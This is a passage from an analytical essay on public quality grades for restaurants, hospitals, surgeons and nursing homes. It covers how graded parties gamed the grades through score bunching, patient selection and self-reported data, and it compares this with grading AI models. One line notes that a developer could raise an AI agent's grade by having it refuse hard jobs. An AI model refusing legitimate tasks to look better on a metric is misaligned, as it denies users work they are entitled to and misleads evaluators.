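Inspectors' leniency near the cutoff could account for some of the gain. Wong and colleagues estimated that without the bunching, 27.4 percent of scores in the graded years would have been in the A range, instead of 30.7 percent. They considered the difference too small to need correcting. It is small compared with a 15-point rise, but it is about one in ten A-range scores, and the method cannot detect inspectors who became more lenient with everyone.

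The pattern of violations is more revealing. The table gives the average points per restaurant on its latest first visit.

| Violation | Year before grading | Third year of grading |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate hand-washing facilities | 1.45 | 0.58 |
| No certified food-safety supervisor on site | 1.37 | 0.79 |
| Rats, mice, roaches or flies | 3.33 | 2.95 |
| Food not cold enough | 2.59 | 2.75 |
| Food not hot enough | 1.39 | 1.36 |

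Most of the improvement came from things an owner can arrange once, such as a working sink and a supervisor with a certificate. Lacking either one carries a penalty of at least 10 points, so fixing it makes an A much easier to get. Keeping food at the right temperature, which takes constant attention, did not improve. Working sinks and trained supervisors do reduce the risk of illness, so this was real progress, but it is also what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts when some tasks are easier to check than others.

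Wong and colleagues say they found no adequate comparison group, because other places have different rules and scoring systems. The city also changed its inspection schedule, fines and available training around the time it introduced the letters. So their study can show that scores improved after 2010, but not how much of the improvement the letters caused.

Grading also reduced the share of inspections that went to the worst restaurants. Before 2010, between 8 and 15 percent of inspections were follow-ups at restaurants that had failed with 28 points or more. Afterwards the share fell below 5 percent, as inspectors spent their time on second visits to settle grades, and 58 percent of those visits went to restaurants that had first scored in the B range. The city hired twenty more inspectors and returned sooner to the worst restaurants, so these may have lost less attention than the percentages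 suggest.

### Did fewer people get sick?

Ho found no health benefit in the program's first 17 months. Calls to the city's complaint line about food poisoning, rodents and similar problems did not change when grading began. Google searches for "food poisoning" followed the same trend in New York City as in Albany, Rochester and New Jersey, which had no grades. These are crude measures, and grades might prompt more people to complain, but Ho argued that a benefit as large as the 20 percent then credited to grading in Los Angeles should have been visible.

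City officials disagreed. Restaurant Dive, a trade publication, reported that salmonella cases in the city fell by 14 percent in 2011, with no similar decline in the rest of the state, Connecticut or New Jersey. But much of that year had passed before inspectors recorded any improvement in kitchens, which makes it harder to credit the program with the decline.

Firestone and Hedberg (2018), in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA*, compared laboratory-confirmed cases in the city and the rest of the state from 1994 to 2015. Between 2010 and 2015, the city's infection rate fell from 15.9 to 10.7 per 100,000 people, while the rate in the rest of the state fell from 12.9 to 11.7. After accounting for earlier trends, they estimated that grading was associated with a decline of 5.3 percent a year relative to the rest of the state.

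Firestone and Hedberg then compared the city with the surrounding counties, which had no letter grades. Relative to the years just before grading, Salmonella infections fell by 8.8 percent a year in the city and by 7.5 percent a year in those counties. They suggest that commuters and visitors benefited from cleaner restaurants in the city. Some surely did, but suburban residents presumably eat most of their meals near home, so they are unlikely to have gained 85 percent as much as city residents. As in Los Angeles, the estimated effect is large when the comparison group is distant and nearly disappears when it is close. The simpler explanation is that something affected the whole region.

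### Diners, sales and fines

In telephone surveys by New York's health department, about 90 percent of respondents approved of the program, and by early 2012 about 81 percent had seen a grade card. Of those who had, 88 percent said they considered the grades when deciding where to eat. Ho obtained the questionnaire from the 2011 survey and found that the 88 percent included 23 percent who did so only "some of the time". Only about a quarter of the people the pollsters tried to reach took part, and their descriptions of their own habits are weaker evidence than their actual spending.

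In 2012, New York Mayor Michael Bloomberg said that total restaurant sales had risen by 9.3 percent, or $800 million. *What a Difference a Grade Makes* reports this claim alongside the restaurant industry's complaint that grading hurt business. The increase doesn't show that grades raised sales, because the city was recovering from a recession and sales might have risen without them. Meltzer, Rothbart and colleagues (2015), in *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?*, found that grading improved inspection scores and reduced fines but had roughly no effect on sales at first. This result and the Los Angeles finding that an A raised a restaurant's revenue could both be true, because diners who switch from a B restaurant to an A restaurant don't change total sales.

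Kang (2015), in *Effect of Information on Consumer Perception*, matched inspection results with ratings from the Zagat restaurant guide for Manhattan. On Zagat's 30-point scale, restaurants with an A scored 0.25 points higher for food, 0.40 higher for service and 0.54 higher for decor, and they charged about 4 percent more. Kang reads this as a sign that diners trust the letter. But an inspection grade does not improve the decor, and the study cannot show whether the A led diners to rate everything else more highly or whether well-run restaurants tend to have both nice rooms and clean kitchens.

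Restaurant owners lobbied over fines. The NYC Hospitality Alliance's *Health Department Letter Grade Reform* lists the changes the trade group won, including a cut in total fines to the level before grading and a waiver of fines for restaurants that reach an A on appeal after a first inspection. The waiver gives an owner with 15 or 16 points a strong reason to contest the points.

### Where the grade appears

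New York requires restaurants to post their grade cards, but some avoided doing so. One commenter on a newspaper's website advised owners to leave the orange C card in the sun for a week until it faded. Several pizzerias, a bagel store and a Dunkin' Donuts registered as supermarkets or wholesalers, which the state inspects but does not grade. According to Untapped Cities, the city fined close to 1,400 restaurants for hiding their grades in the year to mid-2013, and 55 percent of them had a C.

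Wales and England both use a hygiene rating from 0 to 5, but Wales has required businesses to display it since 2013, while display is voluntary in England. An English café with a rating of 1 can leave the sticker off its door, as restaurants with poor grades could in some Los Angeles County cities.

When grades are posted online, the restaurant no longer chooses whether to display them. Ho urged cities to release their full inspection data so that review sites such as Yelp could show hygiene results where people choose a restaurant. The economists Weijia Dai and Michael Luca later tested this with Yelp and the city of San Francisco. Customers' interest in low-scoring restaurants fell once hygiene scores appeared on their Yelp pages, and fell further when Yelp showed a more prominent alert. The same information was already public, which suggests that an AI grade would have more effect on the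 page where people choose a model than in a report on the grader's site.

### Keeping an A scarce

Ho's simplest remedy for San Diego was to raise the cutoff for an A to 95. That would separate restaurants that currently get the same grade, although Louisville's experience suggests that scores would soon cluster at the new cutoff. Ho also proposed printing on each card the share of restaurants with each grade, so that diners would know when an A was common.

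King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, grades restaurants against their neighbors. Since 2017, its window signs have shown one of four faces, from "needs to improve" to "excellent". The county averages a restaurant's last four routine inspections, which reduces the effect of one unlucky visit, and compares the result with those of other restaurants in the same area. If a strict inspector gives every kitchen in an area five extra violation points, their ranking stays the same. Restaurants also can't all drift to the top rating, because each is rated relative to the others.

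The drawback is that the faces mean different things in different places. A kitchen that rates "excellent" in a district of careless restaurants might rate only "good" a few miles away, and if every kitchen in a district improves by the same amount, none gets a better sign. Dubey and Geanakoplos's result that fixed cutoffs draw more effort than grading on a curve also counts against the method. Ho's other proposal avoids these problems by estimating how strict each inspector is and adjusting the scores before applying a single cutoff everywhere. The card could then show the probability that the restaurant would get an A at a future inspection.

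## Hospital report cards, stars and safety grades

Restaurant inspectors look at the kitchen itself, but hospital graders often look at results, such as how many patients die after an operation. Because those results depend partly on how ill the patients were beforehand, a hospital can improve its grade either by giving better care or by treating healthier patients.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

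In December 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around a blocked artery in the heart. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both hospital and surgeon rates in November of that year. Both states used risk adjustment, a statistical correction for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons would not look worse for taking difficult cases.

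*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) explains why surgeons still had reason to avoid the sickest patients. Doctors know things about a patient that the state's records leave out. A weak surgeon who operates only on healthier patients is hard to tell from a strong one, because those patients usually do well with either. A surgeon's death rate is also based on a limited number of operations, so a few unlucky deaths can put a good surgeon at the bottom of a public table. In a survey the paper cites, 63 percent of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

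If surgeons turn sick patients away, the death rate among the remaining patients falls even if nobody's care improves. Dranove and colleagues therefore also followed people who had suffered a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons cannot choose who has a heart attack. The data covered about 1.8 million heart attack patients in Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in treatment and health in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states over the same years.

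Bypass surgery in the two states shifted toward healthier patients. These patients' hospital use in the year before their operation fell by about 4 to 5 percent relative to bypass patients elsewhere, while heart attack patients showed no such drop. Heart attack patients also became slightly more likely to have a bypass, but all the extra operations went to people who had not been in the hospital the year before. Sicker patients got fewer angioplasties, a procedure that opens a blocked artery with a small balloon. The report cards did not cover angioplasty, so Dranove and colleagues suspect that hospitals had become more cautious about all invasive treatment of very ill people.

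These sicker patients, about three in ten of those with heart attacks, did worse as a result. Their chance of returning to the hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, against an average of 9.4 percent for all heart attack patients. Their chance of another heart attack rose by about 0.5 points, against an average of 5.5 percent. Their death rate also rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, but in another the increase was not statistically significant. Healthier patients benefited only from a small drop in heart failure.

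Among people who had bypass surgery, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point, close to what earlier and more favorable studies had found. Dranove and colleagues attribute this apparent improvement to a healthier mix of patients.

One clear benefit of the report cards was that more of the severely ill heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, where they were probably better off. The study also covers at most the first four years of the program, too short a time for weak surgeons to give up the operation or for others to learn to do it better. Dranove and colleagues suggest grading hospitals on everyone who arrives with an illness, because declining to operate on a patient would not remove that patient from the hospital's record. An AI grader faces a similar choice. If it scores agents only on the jobs they attempt, a developer can raise the grade by making its agent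 refuse the hard ones.

### Pride and lost patients

Pennsylvania released a later report card in 1998. Kolstad (2013) used it in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* to examine whether surgeons respond because they fear losing patients or because they dislike finding out that their colleagues do better.

Kolstad separated these motives by working out what each surgeon learned from the report. Surgeons already knew how many of their patients had died, and from the report they learned how many deaths the state expected given how ill those patients were. A surgeon with few deaths might learn that the low number was due to easy cases, and another might learn that a mediocre record was good for such sick patients. What they learned varied between surgeons and was largely unrelated to how many patients they later gained or lost.

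To estimate the financial motive, Kolstad modeled how patients chose surgeons before and after the report, and used the model to predict each surgeon's gain or loss. The average surgeon did about 30 bypasses a quarter. Surgeons the report hurt could expect to lose 1.3 patients a quarter, and those it helped to gain 2.5. At roughly $6,900 of profit per operation, that meant losing about $35,000 a year or gaining $69,000, shared between the surgeon and the hospital.

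The statewide risk-adjusted death rate was 3.42 percent in 1994–95. Kolstad estimated that surgeons' response to patient demand lowered it by 0.12 percentage points (3.5 percent), and that their response to news about their own performance lowered it by 0.45 points (13 percent), nearly four times as much.

Kolstad concluded that detailed clinical data might do more good than the simplified cards most reformers want, and that publication matters less than people assume. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the fourfold gap, because the larger effect covers every motive except money, including both private pride and embarrassment in front of the public. Every surgeon in the study had a public score, so Kolstad could not test how surgeons would have responded to private ones. The experiment with Wisconsin hospitals did compare public and private scores, and its results favored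 publication.

Kolstad also checked whether surgeons had improved their scores by choosing patients. Pennsylvania recorded some conditions, such as diabetes and heart muscle disease, but left them out of its risk adjustment, so surgeons who wanted better scores might avoid patients who had them. Surgeons who learned that they were much worse than they had thought cut their share of such patients by 12 to 26 percent. But these conditions had little effect on the risk of death, and Kolstad calculated that avoiding these patients could explain only about 5 percent of those surgeons' improvement.

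This is good evidence that much of the improvement was real, but it does not contradict the earlier study. Kolstad's test compares surgeons with one another, so it would miss all of them becoming choosier about patients at once. The data also cover only people who had surgery, while the harm that Dranove and colleagues found was mostly to people who did not.

### Which patients could choose

Most bypass operations are not emergencies, so patients and their cardiologists have time to compare surgeons. In *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, Cutler, Huckman and Landrum found that hospitals flagged for high death rates in New York State's report cards lost relatively healthy patients to competitors, and that the flagged hospitals' death rates later fell.

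The economist Devin Pope (2009), in *Reacting to Rankings*, found a similar response to the *U.S. News & World Report* hospital rankings. Changes in rank moved the average ranked hospital's volume of non-emergency Medicare patients by about 5 percent from one year to the next. Pope could separate the effect of a hospital's rank from that of its score because the magazine printed both. Dranove and Jin base their point about published ranks on this study.

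Those hospitals are among the most famous in the country, and some patients travel a long way to reach them. The effect on patients is much smaller across health care as a whole. A Cochrane review of 12 studies by Metcalfe and colleagues (2018) found low-certainty evidence that publishing performance data may make little or no difference to which providers people use, but may slightly improve some patient outcomes.

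Many patients have no real choice of hospital because of an emergency or insurance limits, and others go to whichever surgeon their cardiologist recommends. Hospital grades therefore have to work mainly through how hospitals and doctors respond to them.

### England's star ratings

England gave providers a much stronger reason to respond. From 2001 to 2005 the government rated hospital organizations in the public health service from zero to three stars, and it soon added ambulance services. The rating depended mostly on a few targets, many of them for waiting times. Twelve hospital organizations got no stars in the first year, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

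Wales is a useful comparison because it had a similar public health service but did not publish star ratings. Within the first few years of the ratings, England almost eliminated waits of more than a year for planned hospital treatment. Long waits persisted in Wales, although its health service spent more per person. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in English emergency departments also fell, from 23 percent in 2002 to about 5 percent in early 2004, according to the National Audit Office.

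*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* compares the four countries of the United Kingdom, which all aimed to reach 75 percent of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. England was the only one that tied this target to a public rating, and the only one that met it. The others missed it by so much that England's system would have publicly labeled their services as failing.

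Some of England's reported improvement was not real, however. At some ambulance services, many recorded response times were just under eight minutes and far fewer were just over, a pattern like the one in New York's restaurant scores at 13 points. England's health inspectorate found that about a third of the services had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit. Services also decided which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share they classified that way ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent.

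The waiting times are better evidence of real improvement than the ambulance times, because a hospital would struggle to hide thousands of people who had waited more than a year. But the comparison with Wales cannot separate the effect of publishing the stars from the effect of threatening managers' jobs. Patients' choices can explain very little of the gain, since few patients at the time could choose their hospital and none could choose their ambulance.

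### The US government's stars

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has given American hospitals an overall rating of one to five stars since 2016. It also rates nursing homes. The hospital rating combines dozens of measures in five groups. Deaths, safety of care, readmissions (patients who return soon after discharge) and patients' experience count for 22 percent each, and timely and effective care counts for 12 percent.

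Many hospitals do not have enough data for all five groups. A small rural hospital may do too few operations for its infection rate to be reliable. CMS rates a hospital if it has at least three measures in each of three groups, one of which must be deaths or safety, and spreads the weight of any missing group over the others. If a hospital has scores only for deaths, readmissions and patients' experience, each makes up a third of its rating, and safety does not affect it.

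Since 2021, to make the comparison fairer, CMS has compared hospitals only with others that have scores in the same number of measure groups. As a result, four stars at a small hospital with scores in three groups do not mean the same thing as four stars at a city hospital with scores in all five. The change also does not solve the older problem of differences in how sick patients are. Teaching hospitals tend to receive patients whom other hospitals cannot treat, and risk adjustment can correct only for what the records contain.

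Each year CMS uses a statistical procedure to sort the scores in each peer group into five clusters, and a hospital's cluster determines its stars. In the 2026 ratings, 385 hospitals received five stars, and TechTarget described the results as an overall improvement over those from August 2025. Because the cutoffs change every year, a larger number of five-star hospitals is not in itself evidence of better care.

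Averaging also lets a hospital make up for poor safety with good results elsewhere. Suppose a hospital is 1 point above the national average in every group except safety, where it is 1.5 points below. Its overall score is 0.78 − 0.33, or 0.45 points above average. A hospital that is 0.45 points above average in all five groups gets the same score. A patient who sees only the stars could not tell which hospital had the worse safety score.

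Under the old method, hospitals in the bottom quarter of the country for safety could still get five stars. CMS (2026) called this an "acute concern" in its January 2026 presentation of the new method. Starting with the 2026 ratings, such a hospital can get no more than four stars if it has scores on at least three safety measures. On 2024 data, this cap would have lowered the ratings of 14 of 2,847 hospitals, according to Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026*.

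A tougher rule will replace the cap in 2027 or later. Every hospital in the bottom quarter for safety will automatically lose a star, whatever its rating (CMS, 2025). On the same 2024 data, this would have affected 459 hospitals, or about 16 percent. The rule makes poor safety harder to hide, but like King County's restaurant signs it grades on a curve, so some hospitals will lose a star even if they all improve.

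An AI rating that averaged safety with usefulness, speed and price would have the same weakness. A cap like CMS's would help only if many models had excellent overall scores but poor safety.

### Leapfrog's letters

The Leapfrog Group, an American nonprofit, avoids the averaging problem by grading only safety. Twice a year it gives most general hospitals a letter from A to F, based on up to 22 measures of infections, errors, injuries and the practices that prevent them. Most of the data come from reports that hospitals must submit to CMS, and the rest come from Leapfrog's own survey, which is voluntary.

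Unlike CMS, Leapfrog kept the same cutoffs from spring to fall 2026, so a hospital's two grades are comparable. In the fall, an A required a score of at least 3.202, and anything below 1.837 was an F. Castro (2026) reported in *Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital* that 900 hospitals earned an A, 774 a B, 655 a C, 35 a D and three an F. The A's went to 38 percent of graded hospitals, a far smaller share than among San Diego's restaurants, where A's were universal.

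A small difference in score can still change a hospital's letter. In spring 2026 the University of Virginia's hospital scored 3.18, 0.02 short of an A, according to The Cavalier Daily's *University Medical Center nears top safety grade, looks to improve in November* (2026). State rankings are also unstable where few hospitals are graded. Montana fell from fifth place to 35th in six months when its share of A hospitals dropped from 44.4 to 22.2 percent. Those percentages are consistent with two of nine graded hospitals losing an A.

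Leapfrog's main difficulty has been how to grade hospitals that do not answer its survey. Starting with its fall 2024 grades, it gave them the lowest possible score on some of the survey's measures. Suppose a hospital averages 80 out of 100 on 18 measures and does not report the other four. If every measure counts equally and each missing one scores zero, the hospital's average falls to 65, which lowers its grade from a B to a D under the cutoffs in the earlier example.

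This rule gives hospitals a strong reason to report. It follows the old economic argument that the public should assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. But a hospital may skip a survey because it takes a lot of staff time, and patients cannot tell from the grade whether a hospital did badly or did not answer.

In April 2025 five hospitals in Palm Beach County, Florida, sued Leapfrog. All five belong to Tenet Healthcare, a large for-profit chain, and none had filled in Leapfrog's survey. In their suit, the hospitals called the scoring "deceptive" and too harsh on hospitals that do not take part, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog Group releases Hospital Safety Grades, defying Tenet Healthcare legal threat*. The Leapfrog Group (2025) answered that the five were far worse than other hospitals at protecting patients from preventable errors.

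The five hospitals also got poor ratings from graders that do not use the survey. Stet's *Tenet's 5-star court victory belies 1-star federal ratings* (2026) compared their federal stars with a new ranking from the Mayo Clinic, a nonprofit hospital system, and the table adds Leapfrog's letter grades.

| Hospital | Leapfrog, spring 2025 | Federal stars | Mayo ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delray | F | 1 | Bottom 10% |
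| Good Samaritan | D | 1 | Bottom 10% |
| Palm Beach Gardens | F | 1 | Bottom 10% |
| St. Mary's | D | 1 | Bottom 12% |
| West Boca | F | 2 | Bottom 20% |

The three graders agree that all five hospitals are poor, but their ratings are less independent than they look because all three rely heavily on data that hospitals send to CMS. They disagree about the order of the five. West Boca did best on the federal stars and the Mayo ranking, but Leapfrog gave it an F and Good Samaritan a D. Leapfrog measures only safety and the others measure more, so either order could be right.

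On March 6, 2026, Judge Donald Middlebrooks ruled for the hospitals. He wrote that Leapfrog's grading method had "no scientific basis" and misrepresented hospital safety, violating Florida's law against deceptive trade practices (Bloomberg Government, *Leapfrog Barred from Grading Five Florida Hospitals*, 2026). He also objected that Leapfrog had not been open with the public about how it calculated the grades. The ruling did not find that the hospitals were safe. At trial, Leapfrog's lawyer pointed out that Tenet could have rebutted the grades with its own safety data but never produced any.

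The judge ordered Leapfrog to remove the five hospitals' grades and to warn readers about some of its past ratings. Leapfrog went further and stopped grading any hospital in the country that had not taken part in its survey. In May it left about 450 hospitals without a grade, according to WUSF's *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades* (2026). In the fall it required hospitals to have answered at least one of its last two surveys, and left 447 without a grade.

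That reverses the incentive. A hospital used to lose points for not reporting, and now it can avoid a bad grade that way, just as some Los Angeles restaurants could leave a C out of the window. In fall 2026, 38 hospitals had a D or an F and 447 had no grade, though some of those 447 would presumably have had good grades if they had reported. Hospitals have not rushed to drop out so far, and Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, said a record number were reporting. But a hospital that reported in 2025 and skipped 2026 still gets a grade, so any drop in reporting would take time to show up in the grades.

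A grader could instead publish a letter based on what it can check and print "did not report" next to it. Patients would see both, and the grader would not have to invent a score. The same design would suit an AI grader that sends developers a questionnaire, provided the grader has enough information from other sources to justify a letter.

Leapfrog has appealed to the federal appeals court for Florida, and Georgetown Law's *Good Samaritan Medical Center Inc. et al. v. The Leapfrog Group* lists the case as still in briefing. Leapfrog argues that its grades are opinions protected by the First Amendment (Mayer, 2026, *Leapfrog appeals judge's ruling for South Florida hospitals over safety grades*). If the court agrees, graders would have much more freedom in how they treat companies that withhold information.

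In November 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a second case by suing Leapfrog and Binder in state court. His central allegation is that Leapfrog gave hospitals the lowest possible scores with no data to support them (Gay 2026, *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades*). He also accuses Leapfrog of presenting unvetted penalties as expert-backed grades (LaPointe 2026, *Florida AG sues Leapfrog over 'bogus' hospital grades*).

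Binder suspects that Tenet sued Leapfrog rather than the other graders because Leapfrog promotes its results heavily. Leapfrog buys Google ads and posts videos on TikTok, its site gets about 3.5 million visits a year, and its letters come up first in a search for "hospital grades". The federal stars are less convenient to look up. Tenet's lawyers cited this publicity in their case and told the court that Leapfrog was trying to scare patients. If Binder is right, the features that make a grade easy for users to find and understand also make it more likely that a badly graded company will attack the grader.

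## Nursing home stars and self-reported data

Americans could look up detailed facts about nursing homes for years before anyone graded them. In December 2008 CMS condensed those facts into a rating of one to five stars and left the details on the same website, so researchers could measure what a simple grade adds to information that is already public. The homes supplied much of the data behind their own stars, and for years CMS barely checked it.

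### How the stars work

CMS opened the Nursing Home Compare website in 1998. It first listed basic facts and the violations that inspectors found, then added staffing levels in 2000 and clinical measures, such as the share of residents with pressure ulcers, in 2002. By 2008 it had 19 clinical measures. At a congressional hearing in 2007, Senator Ron Wyden asked why it was easier to shop for a washing machine than for a nursing home, and CMS designed the star ratings in response.

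Under the original system, each nursing home received separate stars for health inspections, staffing and quality measures, plus an overall rating (Perraillon, Konetzka and colleagues, 2019, *Consumer Response To Composite Ratings Of Nursing Home Quality*).

State inspectors visit unannounced about once a year and give each violation points based on how serious and widespread it is. CMS combined the three latest inspections and ranked the homes within each state. The best 10 percent got five stars, the worst 20 percent got one, and the rest were split evenly among two, three and four.

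The other two ratings relied on the homes' own reports. For staffing, each home reported the hours its nurses and aides had worked in the two weeks before the inspection. For quality, CMS used ten clinical measures calculated from assessments that the home's staff filled in for every resident.

CMS started the overall rating from a home's inspection stars. It added a star if the staffing rating was four or five and higher than the inspection rating, and took one away if the staffing rating was one. It then added a star for a five-star quality rating and took one away for a one-star rating. A home with one inspection star could gain only one more, but a home that inspectors considered average could reach five stars, the top grade, because of figures it reported itself.

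### What the stars added

Before 2008 the detailed data had little effect on where residents went. Perraillon and colleagues cite one study that found no meaningful change in homes' market shares and another that found a small shift towards homes with better scores for care after a hospital stay. In one survey, only 28 percent of hospital discharge planners, who arrange patients' next care, used the website.

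Nursing home administrators were more attentive. *Health Care Providers and the Public Reporting of Nursing Home Quality* describes a 2004 survey in which 80 percent of the administrators who responded had looked at their home's first report card. Some measures, including pain and the use of physical restraints, improved after the website began publishing them.

In *Changes in Consumer Demand Following Public Reporting of Summary Quality Ratings*, Werner, Konetzka and Polsky (2016) studied 2.3 million admissions to 16,147 nursing homes between 2005 and 2010. They calculated the rating each home would have had before the stars existed, which let them separate the effect of the stars from what people already knew about the homes' quality. After the stars were introduced, one-star homes lost 8 percent of their market share and five-star homes gained 6.4 percent, while homes in between changed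 little.

The stars were introduced nationwide at once, so Werner and colleagues had no unrated homes for comparison. Perraillon and colleagues instead compared homes just above and just below each cutoff. A home that narrowly earned a fourth star was almost the same as one that narrowly missed it, and homes could not have aimed for the cutoffs because CMS had not published its formula before the first ratings appeared. The table shows how much an extra star changed admissions between the first half of 2008 and the first half of 2009.

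| Extra star | Main sample | Homes in the main sample with free beds | All homes near a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two instead of one | −0.7% | −3.1% | −0.5% |
| Three instead of two | +3.6% | +7.1% | +1.6% |
| Four instead of three | +4.7% | +4.9% | +1.8% |
| Five instead of four | +2.1% | +4.5% | +1.0% |

The main sample contains only homes whose overall rating matched their inspection rating. For a typical home with 180 admissions a year, a fourth star meant about nine more a year. The effect was larger among homes with available beds, as expected if the star was attracting residents. But the estimates shrink in the full sample, and when Perraillon and colleagues widened the comparison from 3 percentile points around each cutoff to 6, the gains from a third or fourth star became indistinguishable from zero.

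The two studies make a good case that a simple grade can influence people's choices where detailed data had not, though only by a few percent per star. The stars did not shift people from one-star to two-star homes, although better choices might matter most at the bottom of the scale. About two-thirds of residents in one-star homes are on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Perraillon and colleagues suggest that these residents may be less likely to see the ratings or may have few good homes nearby. Families may also see little difference between one star and two, and choose the closer home.

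### Home health agencies

Home health agencies send nurses and therapists to patients' homes. There is only weak evidence that Medicare patients act on these agencies' grades, though they seem well placed to do so. They pay nothing for the visits, and more than 80 percent of them live in a ZIP code with at least five agencies.

In July 2015, CMS began rating home health agencies from one to five stars in half-star steps. Li's working paper, *Public reporting and consumer demand in the home health sector*, summarizes a study by Schwartz and colleagues that compared patients' choices before and after the ratings began. Agencies with four or more stars gained 0.88 percentage points of new patients, and those with two and a half or fewer lost 0.68. *Potentially More Out of Reach* likewise found that the share of patients using high-quality agencies rose only from 47.2 to 47.7 percent.

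Li compared home health agencies whose scores were just above or just below the point where they round up to the next half star. An agency scoring 2.251 gets two and a half stars, while one scoring 2.249 gets two. The extra half star raised an agency's share of new patients by 0.25 percentage points, from an average of about 18 percent, and the true effect could easily be zero. Li concluded that the stars are unlikely to improve home health care.

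The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A before-and-after comparison includes large differences in stars, but it also picks up anything else that changed in 2015, such as patients learning by word of mouth which agencies were good. Li's method isolates the effect of the label, but only for a difference of half a star. Patients often face a choice that close, since most agencies have between two and a half and three and a half stars.

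Li's result is also closer to the nursing home result than it seems. The nursing home study reports percentage changes in admissions, while Li reports percentage points of market share. Converted to the same terms, Li's half star raised an agency's business by 1.4 percent, with a margin of error from −3.6 to 6.4 percent. That range includes every gain in the main nursing home sample. Li's more precise estimate, which adjusts for differences between agencies, rules out a gain of more than about 2.3 percent, but that limit is for half a star, while the nursing home gains are for a full star. The evidence is consistent with a small response in both markets.

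Some agencies may also have had no room for more patients. Li found hints that agencies with an extra half star served slightly richer areas, and that some of those short of workers took fewer low-income patients. If so, the stars did more to help agencies select patients than to guide patients' choices.

### Signs of inflation

If a grade attracts residents, nursing homes have a reason to raise it by any means available. Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016), in *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, found that the share of homes with four or five stars overall rose from 35 percent in 2009 to 55 percent in 2013. The share with four or five stars for quality measures rose from about 40 to 60 percent. Staffing ratings also rose, but inspection ratings stayed flat.

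Much of this contrast comes from how CMS set the cutoffs. CMS grades inspection stars on a curve within each state, so about a third of homes would have four or five stars even if every home improved. The staffing and quality ratings could rise. The trend therefore can't show whether care improved, and Han and colleagues needed other evidence.

The study used records from 1,219 California nursing homes. If a home's self-reported ratings reflected real improvement, they should predict its next inspection results, but the correlation was −0.09. The correlation with inspection results from the same year was only about 0.2. Some gap is natural, since inspectors look at things such as food storage that the two self-reported ratings do not cover.

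Han and colleagues also counted patients' complaints to the state. Five-star homes averaged 4.1 complaints if inspectors had given them three stars and 2.4 if inspectors had given them five. Among homes with three inspection stars, those whose self-reported figures lifted them to five had about as many complaints as those that stayed at three, which suggests that the extra stars carried little information about care. Among homes with four inspection stars, however, those that gained a fifth had significantly fewer complaints.

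The complaint counts are an imperfect check. Inspectors visit homes to investigate complaints, so complaints partly determine the inspection rating they are supposed to test. Highly rated homes also tend to be smaller, and smaller homes have fewer people to complain.

Han and colleagues estimated how many homes inflated their ratings by building a model from "honest" homes and looking for others whose ratings were higher than it could explain. They flagged 6 percent of the suspect records, or 12.5 percent with a looser test. These numbers deserve little weight because the model may also flag homes that earned their extra stars. The "honest" group contained only homes with few complaints whose own reports had not raised their rating.

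Large homes, for-profit homes and those with the most money at stake were more likely to be flagged. A three-star home made about $10.44 in profit per resident per day and a five-star home $16.88. For a home with 87 residents, the sample average, the difference is about $200,000 a year, although better-run homes might be more profitable regardless of their rating.

Home health agencies show a similar split between what they report and what others record. According to *Claims-Based vs Agency-Reported Patient Outcomes Among Home Health Agencies, 2013-2019*, the agency-reported share of patients whose walking improved jumped by about 3 percent when star ratings were introduced, while hospital stays, measured from insurance claims, became slightly more common. The agencies' scores had already been rising quickly, so the ratings can't fully explain the increase.

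### Payroll records

The strongest evidence about staffing came when CMS stopped relying on the homes' own reports, which covered two weeks a year. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required payroll data, and in April 2018 CMS began using daily payroll records for the staffing stars. Of more than 14,000 homes, seven in ten had lower staffing under the new method, and average staffing was 12 percent lower, California Healthline reported. The gap was widest at for-profit homes, according to *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*, in the trade publication McKnight's.

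CMS and the industry objected that the two methods covered different periods and counted hours differently, so a gap between them did not always mean that a home had reported falsely. Even a home that reported its two weeks accurately could have misled the public. According to Physician's Weekly, researchers who analyzed a year of the payroll data found that staffing rose in the week before the annual inspection, peaked during it and then dropped. The visits are unannounced, but homes evidently could predict roughly when they would happen.

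In July 2018 CMS gave 1,387 of 15,616 nursing homes one star for staffing because they had too many days without a registered nurse or had not supplied verifiable payroll data, according to KFF Health News' *1,400 Nursing Homes Get Lower Medicare Ratings Because Of Staffing Concerns*. Leapfrog had a similar rule for hospitals that skipped its survey, but nursing homes were legally required to report. The downgrade lowered the overall rating of only about half of the affected homes, and 79 kept five stars overall. A home could keep them if it had five stars for both inspections and quality measures, because the quality bonus cancels the staffing penalty.

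Payroll records are much harder to adjust than a form covering two weeks, but the homes still supply them. The health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, describes them as self-reported.

### Audits and missing falls

The quality measures still depend on homes' assessments of their own residents. One measure is the share of residents who receive antipsychotic drugs, which some homes have used to keep people with dementia quiet. The measure excludes residents with schizophrenia, because they may need the drugs, so a home can improve its score by recording more residents as having schizophrenia.

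In January 2023, CMS announced audits of nursing homes' schizophrenia diagnoses (CMS, 2023). A home that fails gets one star for quality measures for six months, which lowers its overall rating by one star, and the website hides its antipsychotic score for a year (Washington DSHS, *ALTSA Provider Letter*). A home chosen for an audit can skip it by admitting that it coded diagnoses incorrectly (LeadingAge, *CMS Shares Additional Information on Schizophrenia Audits*).

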